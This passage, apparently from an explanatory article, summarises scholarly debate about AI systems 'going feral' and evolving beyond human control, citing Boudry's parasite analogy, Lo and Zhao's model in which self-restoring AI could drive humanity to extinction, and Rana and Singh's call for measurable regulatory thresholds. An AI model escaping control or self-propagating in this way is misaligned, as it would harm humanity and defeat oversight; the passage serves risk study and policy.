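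Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics and thinks some systems will probably go feral eventually. But he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with parasites is less reassuring for AI systems that don't need people. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that can't restore themselves decline along with the people they depend on, which prevents them from driving humanity to extinction, but this limit doesn't apply to systems that can restore themselves.

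In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but say regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether an AI system and its surroundings together have become able to evolve, as well as testing what the model itself can do.
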